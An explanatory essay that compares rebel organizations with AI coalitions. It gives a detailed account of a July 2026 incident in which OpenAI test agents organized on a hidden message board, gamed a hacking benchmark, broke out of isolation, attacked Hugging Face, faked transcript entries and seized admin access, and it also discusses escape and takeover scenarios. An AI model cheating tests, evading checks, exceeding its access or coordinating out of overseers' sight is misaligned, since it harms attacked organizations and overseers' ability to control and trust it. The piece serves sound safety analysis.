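# Could misaligned AI systems build lasting organizations, as insurgent groups do?

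## What a rebel organization needs in order to last, and why the comparison with AI is made

A rebel or insurgent group is an armed organization that fights a government from a weaker position and depends on staying hidden, on civilians or on outside help. Political scientists who study civil war have learned a good deal about how such groups recruit, keep order, raise money and outlive their leaders, and why most of them fail early. Some people who study AI risk now draw on that research. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing organized themselves on an unapproved message board, in an episode that included an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The economist Sylvain Chassang has proposed treating AI agents as insurgents. The open question is whether AI systems with goals of their own, or people who use AI in place of followers, could keep up coordinated action for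 months or years while others try to stop them.

### Capacity and durability

Metz (2024) argues in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency* that insurgency is easier to understand as a strategy than as a type of war or organization. Weak groups turn to it when neither politics nor open battle can get them what they want. They try to prolong the conflict because they expect the government to weaken over time, and groups that grow impatient are often destroyed. An insurgent group therefore has to survive for a long time before its strategy can work.

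Organizational capacity therefore matters more here than any one feat. Capacity is the ability to recruit members, assign and enforce work, obtain resources and replace losses, repeatedly and under pressure. An organization is durable if it keeps that capacity after losing members, leaders, money or its means of communication. A dozen people with a few rifles can ambush an isolated police post without much capacity or durability. Metz calls early violence of this kind "armed theater", since its main purpose is to send a message to an audience. The ambush proves that the group could plan one operation, but not that it can feed itself next month, replace members who die or keep one member from betraying the others to the police.

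A rebel group can also last for years without becoming strong or achieving much. Metz observes that insurgencies built from loose networks of cells are harder to eradicate than those with a formal hierarchy, but have trouble gathering enough power to replace a state.

To last, a rebel organization must do roughly six things. It must recruit, persuading people to accept mortal danger for gains that their neighbours would share without fighting. It must discipline its members so that they carry out orders even where no commander can see them. It must finance itself through taxes, crime, donations or foreign sponsors. It must govern and hide among civilians who could report it, and give them reasons not to. It must hold together when leaders die or factions quarrel. And it must find sanctuary, a place the government cannot reach, where fighters can rest and rebuild. Failing at one of these can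 be enough to end the organization. A binding constraint is a limit that would stop or shrink the organization even if it had everything else it needed.

### Most rebel groups fail early

Most insurgencies never take root, grow strong or reach their goals, according to Metz. Enough of them won during the Cold War that some security experts thought a skilful insurgency was unstoppable, which he calls a mistake. Metz offers this as a general observation and gives no count, but one exists for Uganda.

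Janet Lewis, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to find every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, including those that left almost no trace. Uganda suited this work because it has an amnesty law for former rebels who renounce violence, so the survivors could talk. *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* (Larson and Lewis, 2014) describes about 14 months of fieldwork, which included interviews with former rebels, intelligence officers, local officials and villagers, and drew on the files of the country's Amnesty Commission. A group was included if it had a command structure and had committed, or explicitly planned, at least one act of violence against the state. It counted as "viable" if it kept a base on Ugandan soil with at least 100 troops for at least three months. This is a low bar, and a viable group could still be nowhere near winning.

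Sixteen rebel groups formed in Uganda, and four became viable: the Lord's Resistance Army, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. Lewis reports in *How Insurgency Begins* (2020) that the other twelve could not hold a base in the country for more than a month or two before the government destroyed them or drove them over a border. All sixteen already had a chain of command and a plan of attack. The count excludes people who talked about rebelling but never got that far, so one in four, if anything, overstates would-be rebels' chances of forming a viable group.

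In Lewis's explanation, a new group's survival depends largely on what the government knows about it. The group has few members and few weapons, so even a weak state can crush it after learning who the members are and where they sleep. Nearby villagers usually find out, and if just a few of them tell the government, the rebellion may be over. New groups seldom have the means to punish informers, so they try to win the locals over instead. The Lord's Resistance Army, later notorious for massacres and the abduction of children, began by courting villagers with songs and friendly conversation. New groups also could not count on foreign help when they needed it most. Larson and Lewis found that foreign governments gave substantial weaponry only to groups that had already shown they could fight, typically after two to four years.

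Lewis draws on only sixteen cases from one country and limits the argument mainly to the rural parts of weak states. Measured failure rates are lower for terrorist groups, a category that overlaps with insurgents. *Do 90 Percent of Terrorist Groups Last Less Than a Year?* (Phillips 2017) compared eight global datasets covering 1968 to 2013 and found that between 25 and 74 percent of groups failed in their first year, with an average of about 50 percent. That range is wide enough that the rate clearly depends on which groups a dataset includes. The paper was testing a much-repeated 1992 estimate that perhaps 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year.

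### What the records leave out

Most research on how civil wars start relies on a few standard lists of conflicts. A conflict typically enters such a list only when news reports record at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year, so the lists tend to omit small groups that the army breaks up within weeks. Of Lewis's sixteen Ugandan groups, seven appear in a widely used list from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Only one, the Lord's Resistance Army, appears in another list, the Correlates of War.

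Incomplete lists of rebel groups can lead to overestimates of how often the groups survive. The full count gives a survival rate of four in sixteen, or 25 percent. The Uppsala and Oslo list could give a rate as high as four in seven, or 57 percent, if it included all four viable groups. The Correlates of War includes only one Ugandan group, which lasted more than two decades, so someone using that list might conclude that Ugandan rebels always survive. It also dates the start of that group's conflict to 1993, five years after the group formed, and so leaves out the period when the group was weakest.

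Datasets also miss many armed groups outside Uganda. Lewis gathered data on 83 groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Gjerløw, who reviewed the book for the Oslo institute, notes that only 32 percent of them appear in the institute's own joint dataset. Of the 189 quantitative articles on conflict that Lewis found in ten leading journals, 147 used that dataset or a similar one. The terrorism datasets behind Phillips's average may also miss the shortest-lived groups, in which case the true rate of first-year failure is above 50 percent.

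New rebel groups are also hard to detect because their early violence tends to be minor and anonymous and looks like crime, as *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (2025) explains. Mozambique's government at first dismissed the attacks that began an Islamist insurgency in the north as ordinary crime. Fewer than a quarter of the African rebel groups in Lewis's data carried out an attack with 25 recorded deaths in their first year. Worldwide, about 42 percent of the groups that went on to fight a large civil war stayed below 25 battle deaths for at least their first year. A group that is quiet in its first year may therefore still become dangerous, although most such groups stay quiet.

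The absence of failed rebellions from the record misled rebels as well as scholars. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, took power in 1986 after a rebellion that began with 26 men, and most of the former rebel leaders in the Ugandan interviews cited his example and asked why they could not do the same. Metz uses the term "the myth of the guerrilla" for this skewed sense of the odds, which draws people into insurgency.

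Public knowledge of AI misconduct has a similar gap, because it covers only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. An AI agent that tried something forbidden and gave up after an hour may leave as little evidence as a rebel group that dissolved in its first week, and an agent that succeeded quietly may leave even less. Nobody can yet calculate a failure rate for AI organizations, and one spectacular case is a poor basis for guessing it.

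### Agents, instances, weights and compute

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto suitable hardware and runs them. The hardware and running time are called compute. Each running copy is an instance, and thousands of instances can share the same weights. An agent is a model running with tools and a task, able to act over many steps. *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, by the computer scientist Newport, describes the mechanism as a loop in which an ordinary program prompts the model for an action, carries it out, sends back the result and repeats. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* also gives a fairly mundane explanation of a "swarm" of such agents.

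A misaligned AI system is one that pursues ends its developers or users did not intend and would not approve. The definition does not require malice. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used "rogue" in Scientific American in July 2026 to mean behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, not a model developing malicious goals of its own. A cyber security specialist quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* went further in playing down the July events, attributing them to careless engineers and a system that did what it was told, and said that capability is not intent.

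The objection is a strong one here because an organization needs a purpose that persists. Rebels still have their purpose after an ambush, but an agent that breaks rules to get a better score on a test may have no reason to do anything once the test is over. But the July episode was not the only one. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and then wiping the evidence. The institute called some of this activity "sustained". Rebels also cover their tracks, whatever the agents' motive was, though agents that do this are still a long way from an organization.

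Two kinds of actor could try to build a lasting rebel organization. An AI coalition is several AI agents working together toward ends their developers did not approve. An AI-enabled human faction is a group led by people that uses AI for work that would otherwise require more members. The faction starts with human purposes, bodies, bank accounts and leaders whom the police can arrest. The coalition has none of these and may also lack a lasting purpose. Because of these differences, evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

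### What AI systems had already done by late 2026

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) distinguishes four types. Breaking in means getting unauthorized access to somebody else's computers, by technical means or by trickery. Breaking out means leaving the closed environment where developers have placed a system. A full escape would put a working copy of the model on hardware that its developer does not control. Insider infiltration would involve AI systems working against an organization in which they hold a trusted position. Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had both happened, and that full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical but perhaps close. The Hugging Face incident involved both breaking out and breaking in. An agent got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems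 to get the hidden answers to its test.

In the terms of civil war research, a break-in or a break-out is an operation, like the attack on the police post. Only a full escape would give an AI system anything resembling a base, and even then a copy of the weights on a stolen server would need either compute that somebody pays for or a server owner who doesn't check. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a similar distinction by Samuel Hammond, a writer on AI policy, between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The agents that wiped their traces suggest that a system can do some of this evading without escaping.

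*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* (2026) recounts a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players unplugged every server in the world after an AI went conspicuously rogue. The shutdown took months, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players largely agreed that it would find some way to rebuild its power and that they had lost. This result reflects the players' beliefs, and they assumed the AI was superintelligent. Twelve of sixteen Ugandan rebel groups failed at the equivalent step, moving from hiding to power. Whether AI systems would fail there too has to be argued separately for each constraint.

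### The test for each constraint

Rebels have to recruit, keep discipline, raise money, hide, stay united and find sanctuary. For each of these, we need to establish whether AI systems face the same constraint, a weaker one, or a different one. For example, starting another instance requires compute but no persuasion. AI systems therefore seem to face a different constraint on recruitment, and whether it is weaker depends on how hard compute is to get.

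The comparison could fail because much of what researchers know about rebels concerns people with bodies, families and a fear of death. A government can jail a fighter, threaten his village or offer him an amnesty, and each of these works because he has a life to lose or return to. An AI instance has no village to threaten, and shutting it down may not weaken a coalition if another instance with the same weights and a record of the work can carry on. If fear and family ties explain most of why rebel groups fall apart, we can learn little about AI from that finding, and an AI coalition might prove much harder to break up. The comparison would also fail if AI agents had no lasting aim, since they would drift apart even if nobody attacked them.

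AI agents also differ from Lewis's rebels in their setting. The rebels formed where the state could see little, and few groups form where it sees a lot. Uganda's government came to see much more. According to *Kinship and insurgency* (Merriman, 2020), a report of a talk by Lewis, every village came to have a security representative, and by then no rebel groups were operating in the country. AI agents mostly run on machines that companies own and could watch closely, which should make rebellion about as difficult there as it had become in Uganda. But Newport complains that the firms let agents with hacking tools run for days and made no attempt to monitor them.

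## How about 1,200 AI agents organized themselves in July 2026

The agents in the July incident ran for days with nobody watching, which gave them time to build something like an organization. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on much of its other work, but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version now in use would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

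This history comes mainly from three outside researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on the messages the agents posted and on about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. Claims about what an agent believed or wanted rest mostly on that written reasoning.

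### Impossible tasks and an erased message board

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with one specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called the flag. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks have no solution, because the flaw does not lead to the flag. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so most of the agents there were stuck.

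The agents were also unusually persistent. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' habit of leaving messages to training. Some agents had learned to cooperate through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and further training reinforced this behaviour.

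The first known request on a message board dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it needed. It left the note on a service that OpenAI's agents shared for installing software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and soon they were giving each other advice on reaching the internet. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious network activity to a test whose agents were using it, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 6 July, which erased the board before the leaders in charge of the response realized it existed. Testing resumed on 7 July.

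### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July some of them found a new way to leave short messages on the shared service. The message board that became popular began at about 23:00 UTC, when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had started a smaller board five hours earlier, and it seems to have thought that all the agents had discovered messaging at the same time. On the first night, the agents on the board had no command structure or plan of attack, so they would not have qualified for Lewis's list of rebel groups.

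In the first hour, an agent proposed a method for calculating the correct flag for any task without doing the task, and within a few hours another agent had confirmed that it worked. But the agents had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag without doing the task. Most of the board's later work went into getting around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

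This mistake led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and AI models. Agents were looking for records of other test runs stored there that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. By late afternoon most of the traffic on the board was about the attack. In all, about 700 agents took part.

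At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect an outside process killed the runs, because they saw no agents mention that many budgets would run out at once. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Between the board's start and the end of that day, about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

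### Joining

Most of these agents joined without being recruited, after coming across the messages while searching the shared service for a way to cheat. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched took part, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to do so.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent went on to join it. Some may have helped only briefly. All 533 also belonged to a group that was already working out how to cheat, so their response is weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would treat an invitation to hack a company.

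To learn why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag their motives. An agent could have several. The model tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for a solution or for records of other attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 44 as simply exploring an opportunity. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. The investigators had no time to check the tags closely, but the differences between these counts are large enough to suggest that most agents joined because they expected to find something useful for passing the test, and that few joined because another agent had told them to.

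Once inside, the agents were surprisingly generous. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, where members benefit from others' work without contributing. The agents may have cooperated easily because most were copies of the same model and had similar problems. They often understood messages that seemed far too short for a stranger to understand.

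Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others taking control of Hugging Face's machines and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't."

### Who gave the orders

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same impossible task as the founder introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. OpenAI allowed this agent to use much more computing on the task than the founder. The founder reasoned that it could "take over research" and posted a file of its own findings. The successor took a similar name and decided to hand out work instead of doing everything itself.

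While it was active, the successor sent roughly 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

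The successor sent about a tenth of the assignments, which is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but it did not command the others. It did not lead the attack on Hugging Face either. A different agent found the way in, another set up a place on the board for organizing the work, and others then sorted the attackers into what they called "lanes". The successor sent some assignments hoping that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test, and it appears to have lost interest when agents found no connection.

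The board's structure looked more like one of Metz's loose networks than like an army. Such networks struggle to concentrate their power, but several hundred of the agents gathered around one target within a morning. This suggests that slow communication and distrust, rather than the lack of a hierarchy, may cause much of the difficulty for human networks.

### Rules and how agents broke them

With so many agents sharing files and machines, they got in each other's way, and within days they had developed rules to prevent it. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to let them proceed, or VETO to block a plan. Each shared resource had an "owner" that decided when others could use it.

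The rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only one agent was supposed to change a certain shared file. The file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO" before emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent, the one that had found the way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

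At other times the rules barely constrained the agents. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI describes an agent that ignored other agents' requests to pause while its programs kept blocking a queue they needed. The affected agents could complain or undo the damage, but they seem to have had no way to punish anyone.

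Even so, orders influenced what agents did. OpenAI also describes an agent that was going to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system but stopped because it judged that this would do real harm. Another agent then wrote "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took the message as authorization and carried on, though neither agent had the authority to approve the other's actions.

Anyone could post under any name, and so could give such an order. On the morning of 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unintended action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, using a secret key to produce a code that others could check with a published key. By the end of the day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that the same agent had written two messages, but not that others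 should obey it. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

### Sacrifice

Some of the board's experiments could help only other agents. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so if it arranged a test of what the scorer did next, only agents still working could use the result. Other experiments risked breaking the program that the agent needed for its own task. The successor assigned several long-running agents to recruit volunteers, usually from agents with little budget left.

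Recruiters could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment of this kind, then asked for a two-hour delay. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save "hundreds". In its reasoning, KAM1196A mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to keep its promise. It is unclear whether it did. On 9 July, another agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently and promised to report back. Its transcript ends right after the attempt, and within about ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. The agent that first proposed testing the scorer in this way backed out of a more ambitious version minutes before its own turn, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

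Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, saw "enlightened self-sacrifice" among the agents and worries that AI systems coordinate both better and much faster than people (Clark 2026, *Import AI 471*). The evidence for sacrifice is weaker than that phrase suggests. Agents that had seen the calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would now fail them whatever they did. Many volunteers were poisoned or had almost no budget left, so by their own reckoning they were giving up very little. One poisoned agent with a very large budget hesitated, came under pressure, and agreed, saying its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The check these agents feared did not exist, so they could in fact have passed and were giving up more than they believed.

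### Nobody informed

Informers destroyed many young rebel groups in Uganda, but no agent reported this group to a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board, as if it were the proper authority. OpenAI reports that some agents even took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data, so there was opposition within the group, but those agents did not involve a human.

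Secrecy does not explain why the board survived. The agents' messages were stored on a service that OpenAI ran, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to escape human notice. When the agents tried to deceive, they targeted automated checks. OpenAI's staff had come across the earlier board in May and June. OpenAI had much of the kind of information that a government needs to crush a small rebel group, but did not understand what it meant.

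### What the agents failed to achieve

The organization failed at its own aim. By 13 July no agent had found a general way past the imagined check, and the attack on Hugging Face had turned up little that helped. OpenAI concludes that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

Wijk and colleagues credit the board with several technical results that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, but they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Mistakes spread through the board as easily as discoveries. For instance, agents' machines occasionally reset themselves, and one agent thought it had found a regular pattern in the resets. It persuaded others to hurry their plans before the next wave, which did not come when it had predicted.

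The mistake about scoring was harder to correct because the test stopped each agent once it handed in the calculated flag, so the agent could not tell the others that the flag had been accepted. A human group in the same position would eventually hear from someone who had tried the simple way and succeeded.

It also depended on OpenAI to exist. OpenAI ran the agents on its computers and set the budgets that determined how long each could last. The agents had taken over some outside machines, but they used these to reach the internet, store files and stage attacks, not to run copies of themselves. Running copies there would have been a full escape in Sourbut's terms.

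Because of this dependence, the sudden stop on 12 July removed many of the organization's members along with most of its coordinators, so it doesn't show the effect of decapitation (the killing or capture of a group's leaders) alone. Activity on the board fell sharply but did not cease. On 13 July a new coordinator was giving orders, and the remaining agents returned to OpenAI's shared software service and gained administrator access to it. The organization had kept some capacity despite its losses, if only for another day in the period that Wijk and colleagues examined.

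### After 13 July

According to OpenAI, agents worked their way further into the company's internal systems between 13 and 19 July, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face.

By then, Wijk and colleagues saw, a later set of agents had rediscovered the board and begun signing messages, though they did not study this wave. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra interprets this as later agents building on their predecessors' work. This may be the most important episode for the question of durability, because the later agents needed only the files the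 earlier ones had left, without any contact with them or the same weights.

OpenAI wiped the earlier board on 6 July, and agents had a new one two days later, which supports the same conclusion. These agents had no access to the old messages, but OpenAI notes that it trained their model while the old board was in use. The habit of looking for such a channel may therefore have persisted in the model's weights.

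Shutting everything down took OpenAI at least nine days, even though it owned all the machines. On 20 July its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July the company believed it had stopped all work that used this family of research models. On 29 July it shut down a saved version of the model that it had missed.

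### How reliable the account is

The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details from their report. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far more than three people could read. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which Wijk and colleagues think may have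 exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they admitted they could not rule it out, as the news site Platformer pointed out. Agents in the incident had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell.

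These problems affect some findings more than others. The estimate of the organization's size is fairly reliable because it comes from stored messages, and the investigators found the likely author in the transcripts for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. The figures for motives and for the successor's influence are less certain because they depend on an AI model's interpretation. The same model also selected the stories of sacrifice as interesting, and it may have left out a great deal of aimless or selfish behaviour.

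### Whether the agents had gone rogue

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, one of the investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion. In her personal view, quoted by Platformer, the incident went more than half of the way from the simple cheating on tests that researchers were documenting six months earlier to a complete AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking over an AI company. She argues that if agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness grow as much again, they may try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside the company that made them.

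Sceptics, including the technology site Techdirt and the computer scientist Vishal Misra in an Associated Press report, say that the agents were pursuing the task they were given. The motives that Wijk and colleagues recorded partly support this, since nearly every agent in the sample wanted to know how to satisfy the scorer. None of the stated motives involved power for its own sake or harm to people.

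But the task was narrower than the sceptics' description implies. Agents were instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. They discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it, so they were pursuing a passing score and had given up on the task as set. Some also worked on projects that could not improve their own score. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original challenge into work for the swarm. Agents that began with the same narrow goal had started to take goals from each other, which is harder to explain as obedience to OpenAI.

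Part of the disagreement is over the word "rogue". The agents had clearly gone rogue in Hobbhahn's sense, but not in Hammond's stricter sense, because they never left OpenAI's servers and most of them never seem to have thought about human control.

Cotra's forecast depends on whether agents would come to share an aim that outlasts the test, and the evidence on this so far favours the sceptics. The agents' common purpose came from a set of broken tasks. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Rebels, by contrast, usually stay committed to their cause when their orders are reworded.

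## Recruitment: why people join rebels, and what would make AI agents or human helpers join

If a rebellion wins land reform or independence, everyone in the region benefits, including people who stayed home, but only the fighters risked their lives. Commitment to the cause therefore does not fully explain why anyone fights for it. Political scientists call this the collective action problem, in which everyone gains if enough people act, but each person is better off letting others do it. The economist Mancur Olson described the problem for groups of all kinds in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and Gordon Tullock applied it to revolutions in 1971.

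### The arithmetic of joining

In the simplest version, a self-interested person joins when

(change in the chance of success × benefit) + selective incentive > cost

The change in the chance of success is the difference this one recruit makes. A selective incentive is a reward only for those who take part, such as pay, loot or protection, or a punishment only for those who refuse, such as a beating.

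Suppose victory is worth 1,000 to a villager, one more fighter raises the chance of victory by 0.001, and fighting brings a loss of 10 in danger and missed work. Joining then gives the villager an expected gain of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, which is 9 less than the loss. The villager will stay home unless the rebels offer an incentive worth more than 9. A leader who wants 1,000 fighters needs more than 9,000 in incentives, even though each fighter would be far better off if they all joined and won.

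Mark Lichbach's *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995) lists the ways to overcome this problem. Rebels can pay people, appeal to shared values, get neighbours to promise that each will join if the others do, or have a leader force them to join. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, add that the problem affects followers more than founders. A few people are always willing to run great risks to start a rebellion, and most of them fail for lack of followers. They cite the economist Paul Collier's comparison of the Michigan Militia, which never grew beyond a handful of part-time volunteers, with the FARC in Colombia, which grew to about 12,000 people.

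### If a thousand copies decide alike

Now suppose the villagers are replaced by 1,000 copies of one AI model that all decide alike, so either all of them join or none do. If their contributions add up, joining raises the chance of success from 0 to 1. That is worth 1,000 to each copy, at a cost of 10, so there is no collective action problem and nobody has to offer an incentive.

Much weaker agreement between the copies' choices would be enough. If one copy's joining makes each of the other 999 one percentage point more likely to join, it brings an average of about ten others with it. Its choice is then worth about 11, more than it loses by joining.

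But to join, each copy would also have to treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, or as deciding for all of them. If the copies count only what their own actions cause, each will take the others' choices as fixed, find that joining brings a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, and stay out. Decision theorists have argued for decades over which way of reasoning is right, and nobody can assume that an AI model will settle on one of them.

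The example also assumes that the copies want the same thing and that all of them get it if they succeed. Copies that each want to pass their own test have no such common benefit. Agreement among copies can also work against a coalition, because if one copy would refuse, they all would, and a developer who tested a few would know what to expect of the rest.

Current AI agents can make different choices in very similar situations, even when they run on the same model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to 408 agents that ran on the same model and had the same rule against cheating. In the first round, 133 of them cheated. Some of the difference in behavior probably comes from differences among the 17 problems used. In July 2026, a few agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face while hundreds of others took part.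 Sharing weights makes agents' choices similar, but those choices also depend a great deal on what each agent has just read and done.

### Money attracts the wrong people

Rebel leaders can attract recruits by paying them, but pay also attracts people who only want the money. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argues that leaders cannot tell which recruits are committed. A group with money from minerals, drugs or a foreign sponsor can reward recruits at once, which attracts opportunists. A poor group can only promise rewards after victory. Few people will accept hardship now for such a promise unless they believe in the cause or trust the person making it, so the hardship deters opportunists. Poor groups therefore recruit through ties of family, ethnicity, religion or politics, which make promises easier to believe.

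Weinstein compared four organizations. The National Resistance Army in Uganda, which Museveni started with 26 men, had almost no outside money and relied on political education and local ties. Renamo in Mozambique had sponsors from the start, first the white minority government of Rhodesia and then South Africa, and became notorious for its brutality toward civilians. The other two were parts of the Shining Path in Peru. Its core in the poor highlands of Ayacucho grew out of a university circle around the philosophy professor Abimael Guzmán, whose followers spent years on political study before their first attack in 1980. Its branch in the Upper Huallaga valley lived off the coca trade, and its recruits were less committed and harder to control. The comparison within Peru is the most persuasive, since both groups had the same ideology and national leadership and differed mainly in their access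 to money.

Humphreys and Weinstein (2006), in *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War*, tested part of the theory with a survey of more than 1,000 former fighters in Sierra Leone. The factions that abused civilians most were those that had recruited with material rewards, were more ethnically mixed and lacked ways to punish misconduct. This fits the theory, although abuse is only an indirect sign of what kind of people had joined. The theory accounts less well for the survey's finding that most members of the Revolutionary United Front, the main rebel group, had been abducted rather than attracted by money or belief.

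Kalyvas and Kocher raise two further objections. First, someone who joins for loot may later become a disciplined fighter through training and experience. Second, a group full of undisciplined looters could survive only against an extremely weak state. If so, Weinstein's rich groups result as much from weak governments as from money.

Opportunists may also be harder to scare off than the theory suggests. In *Rebel Motivations and Repression*, Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr model a rebellion whose members divide the material rewards among themselves if they win. Suppose ten rebels have a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, so each can expect 5. If repression halves both their number and their chance of winning, each remaining rebel can still expect 5, because the shares have doubled. Pride in having fought for a good cause does not grow when others drop out, so in the model repression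 has less effect on groups motivated by material rewards than on groups motivated by pride.

The agents of July 2026 wanted a reward that they did not have to divide among themselves. What one agent learned about the scorer was just as useful to the others, and sharing it took only a short message. Their sharing is therefore weak evidence that AI agents would solve a collective action problem in which each has to give up something it wants.

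### Staying out can be as dangerous as joining

Staying at home in a civil war is often dangerous too, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. If a villager can expect harm worth 12 from staying out and 10 from joining, joining is safer, and the rebels don't need to offer anything.

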